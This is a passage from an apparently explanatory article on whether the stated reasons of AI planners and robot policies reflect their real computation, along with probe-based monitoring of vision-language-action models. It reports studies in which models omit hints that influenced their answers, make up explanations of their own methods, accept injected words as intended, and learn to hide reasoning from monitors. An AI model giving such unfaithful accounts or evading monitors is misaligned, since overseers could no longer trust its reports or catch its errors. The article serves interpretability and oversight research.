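Here $q^*$ is the angle the policy requested, $q$ is the actual angle, $\dot{q}$ is how fast the joint is turning, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed settings. If the joint is 2 degrees short of its target and $K_p$ is 5 newton-meters per degree, the first term contributes 10 newton-meters. This explanation of the torque is exact, and an ordinary log can record all of it, but nobody can yet put into words why the policy requested that angle.

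### Can a model report its own workings?

Asking the model about its reasoning may not get around these problems. The best-known experiments used language models without robots, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning trace included it. In these cases, the hint appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek R1's. Rewarding correct answers during training raised the rate at first, but it soon leveled off. Wu, Matsushima and Ota cite a newer paper with a similar conclusion, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026). The order of objects in a robot's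 state snapshot could likewise influence its planner without appearing in the reasoning trace.

A model may also describe a method that it didn't use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from people's writing, much as the ECoT policy learned its reasons from Gemini.

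There is some evidence that language models have limited self-knowledge. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey found the pattern of internal numbers that represents a concept, added it to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and it almost never reported an injection when there was none. This is a real ability, because the concept appeared nowhere in the text. But a model that fails to report about four out of five such changes would be a poor source of evidence for an accident investigation.

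In another of Lindsey's tests, the experimenters put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. If they had also injected the matching concept earlier, the model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. This result is more worrying for anyone who reads stated reasons because, by analogy, a planner might defend a call that something else had caused.

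### When the task needs the text

The hint experiments may understate how well written reasoning reflects a model's computation in general, because a model can use a hint to a multiple-choice answer without writing anything. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text that rationalizes an answer from text that does part of the computation. If a model can't solve a task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text. When the researchers made the hints harder to use, so that the models had to work through them, it became much easier to detect that the models were using them. The models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with considerable help, such as detailed written strategies.

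This argument seems sound, but it covers fewer robot decisions than one might hope.

| Decision | Is the text necessary? |
|---|---|
| Work out that the robot must inspect table 2 before it fetches a loaded box | Possibly, unless the prompt already contains the solution |
| Choose a screwdriver over a power drill | Probably not; one step is enough |
| Identify the target when only the trace names it | Yes |
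| Nudge left around a parked truck | Probably not; the camera images are enough |
| Close the gripper | No |

DeepThinkVLA succeeds 91% of the time without its reasoning text, so it doesn't need that text for most of its tasks, as long as the instruction is correct. Removing the text is the right way to test whether the robot needs it.

For rented planners, the argument applies mainly to text that the operator can't read. If o3 needed many steps to plan the detour to table 2, it could do that work in its hidden reasoning and then write a `reflect` entry. The entry would be a short report on finished work, so it wouldn't have to contain any of the steps.

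A developer could try to make the planner's reasoning visible by turning hidden reasoning off and having the planner think in `reflect`. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and, at most effort settings, Claude Haiku 5.5 allow this, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 don't. The models that allow it are smaller or cheaper, so the robot might plan less well. A worse plan might still be the better choice for a slow task near people if an operator can read it and stop it.

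### Reading the network directly

Engineers who run their own policy can examine its internal numbers. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a fact, such as which object the user requested, from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the fact is present in a form that simple arithmetic can extract, but the policy may not use it.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, show how much the two can differ. They took scenes in which a robot had learned to fetch one object and changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, without changing the robot's starting position or the destination. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which learn to predict video of the scene as well as movements. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot clearly went for each object.

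| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With the original instructions, all four policies succeeded in more than 98% of attempts on these simulated tasks. An operator who saw only those results would reasonably conclude that the robots were following instructions.

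Linear probes on the two VLAs nevertheless identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. This is partly expected, because the probes read the numbers the network computes for the words of the instruction, and one of those words is the object's name. But the result does rule out the explanation that the network loses the name altogether. The probes also identified the scene almost perfectly from the same numbers, so those numbers also contained information from the images.

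The policies did use language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on these tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, where every task shares one scene, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. This matches what Trinh and colleagues found for reasoning traces. In both cases, words matter most when the image can't reveal the task.

To find out whether new instructions reached the part of the network that produces movements, the researchers used an action readout. The network normally converts its numbers into a movement only at the last layer. They applied that same conversion at every earlier layer $l$ and at each step $s$ of turning noise into movement, which gives a rough guess at the movement so far. They then measured how much a changed instruction $q$ shifted the guess:

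$$D_q^{(s,l)} = \frac{1}{d}\left\lVert \hat{a}_q^{(s,l)} - \hat{a}_{\text{orig}}^{(s,l)} \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the guessed movement and $d$ is the number of actions in it. Random sentences generally shifted the guess most, followed by the names of other objects on the table and then the names of absent objects. So the new name affected the computation of the movement. But the measure gives only the size of the shift, and the arm usually still went to the original object.

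Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the movement through the network's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. If $e_{ij}$ is the total that input token $j$ adds to movement token $i$, its share is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij} \rVert_2}{\sum_{j'} \lVert e_{ij'} \rVert_2}$$

For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The shares are a poor guide to behavior, because a small contribution can be decisive if it arrives in the right place, although Jiang and colleagues treat the low shares as part of the explanation for the failures. A random sentence cut π0.5's success by about a third on both the LIBERO object tasks and the standard RoboTwin tasks, even though the instruction's share was about 15 times larger on LIBERO.

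The problem may begin with training on the robot tasks. Before that training, π0.5's internal numbers for different instructions grouped mainly by the requested object. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. This is consistent with a policy that has learned to associate each scene with one task, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the regrouping causes the failures.

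This matters for anyone who wants to add internal measurements to a decision record. According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers have already used probes on a VLA to monitor which objects and actions it represents. In one of their examples, a user requests the barbecue sauce and π0.5 reaches for the tomato sauce. A probe's output could be "target: barbecue sauce" with near-total confidence throughout. An operator who took this for the robot's goal would conclude that the arm had missed, and might recalibrate it even though it was working correctly.

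Changing the internal numbers is more informative than reading them. Jiang and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies that make such changes. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant and colleagues inserted internal activity into VLAs. Like Jiang and colleagues, they found that π0.5's behavior responded weakly to prompts whose content a probe could detect. *VLA-Trace* blocks chosen attention connections to find which routes control the movement, and the routes differ between models. Because these tests change numbers instead of words, they can test a movement that has no written reason, provided the engineer has the policy's weights and enough saved data to recreate the moment.
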